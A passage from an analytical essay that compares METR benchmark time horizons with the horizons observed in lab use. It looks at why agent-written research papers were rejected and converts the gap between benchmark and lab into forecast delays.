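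The agents also used their time badly. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewer built into their setup never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A repeat of one of the two runs, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

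These failures are about what METR's scale predicts. Each original paper took its authors months, so it was a research project rather than a single cycle. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has about a 7% chance of completing a 500-hour task, so two rejections out of two don't show that horizons fail to carry over.

How the agents failed is more informative about research cycles. They ran every experiment successfully but misjudged what the results meant. Interpreting results is the last step of a cycle and takes a person only a few hours. Longer time horizons might not fix this if they come mostly from better engineering.

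Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one supports the idea that the agents' success depends on having a score. Claude agents recovered 97% of the possible gain in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, while the two researchers recovered 23%. This was also an open research problem, but people had chosen it and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell whether an idea had helped. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which the score didn't measure.

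There is some evidence that agents' judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, with access to how each session ended, rated the model's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best November 2025 model and 64% of the time for the best April 2026 model. Because the test included only moments where the researcher had gone wrong, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. But this bias is the same for both models, so the improvement between them is probably real.

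The evidence against agents comes from five runs on two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at frontier labs depends on open-ended questions like these, rather than on improving a metric that someone has already defined. They plan to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

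### The gap as a delay

A forecaster can turn the gap between benchmark and lab into a delay by calculating how long the benchmark horizon takes to grow by the same factor. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is 12.4 times the 15 minutes that Naam read from OpenAI's chart, or 3.6 doublings. That is a delay of 11 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or 16 months if it doubles every 131. METR's earlier measurements give a similar delay, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks in February 2025, 14 months before Mythos Preview.

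The 50% horizons give a similar delay. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, 18 times shorter than the working week reported for the best models this autumn. That gap is 4.2 doublings, or 12 to 18 months. If the delay stayed constant, agents would first be able to complete 80% of 20-hour cycles between October 2027 and July 2028, rather than between November 2026 and March 2027.

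Naam's own ratios are larger. In November he put the benchmark horizon at 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, which would mean a delay of 15 to 23 months at the same two rates. He estimated the horizons of newer models from their scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, not from METR's measurements, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling.

All of these delays compare measurements that differ in several ways. The 3.1-hour figure is for a single Anthropic model, while OpenAI's figures average over the models its researchers used from January to July. METR's programs score finished work, whereas OpenAI's classifier infers from the record of a session whether the researcher got what they wanted.

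METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If the classifier's estimate of 15 minutes was for a researcher who knows OpenAI's code, it could correspond to anywhere from 75 minutes to 4.5 hours on METR's scale. Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours is within that range, so this difference alone could account for the whole gap.

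That wouldn't remove the delay, though. A lab researcher who says that a cycle takes 20 hours also means 20 hours for someone who knows the code. If newcomers would need 5 to 18 times as long, the same cycle would take 100 to 360 hours on METR's scale, and an agent would need a correspondingly longer benchmark horizon. If horizons double every 131 days, forecasters who compare METR's hours directly with a lab's hours would get a date 10 to 18 months too early.

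Treating the gap between the lab and benchmark horizons as a fixed delay also assumes that both grow at the same rate. If the lab horizon stayed at 15 minutes while the benchmark horizon kept doubling, the delay would grow by a month every month and the lab horizon would never reach the length of a research cycle. In the estimates from OpenAI's November figures, the 50% horizon on lab tasks is 2.2 hours, and it would reach 20 hours in early 2028 if it doubled every five months. The 80% horizon rose from about 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, and at that rate it would take more than nine years to reach 20 hours. Seven months of data from one company is too little to support either extrapolation.

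Lab figures may make agents look worse than they are. Researchers often start with a vague request and explain what they want as they go along, which counts as an intervention even if the agent has done nothing wrong. They also step in when they see an agent heading in the wrong direction, before it has failed, whereas METR lets its agents carry on, and some of them recover. Nobody has measured how many of the tasks on which OpenAI's researchers intervened would have succeeded anyway.

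Changes in the work that researchers delegate can also hide progress. As agents improve, people give them harder problems, and OpenAI found in September that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before. If the new tasks are harder in ways that the estimated hours don't capture, success at a given length can stay the same while the agents get better. Selection can also make agents' horizons look longer than they would be on a whole research cycle, because researchers don't delegate tasks that they expect an agent to fail, and those tasks never enter the figures.
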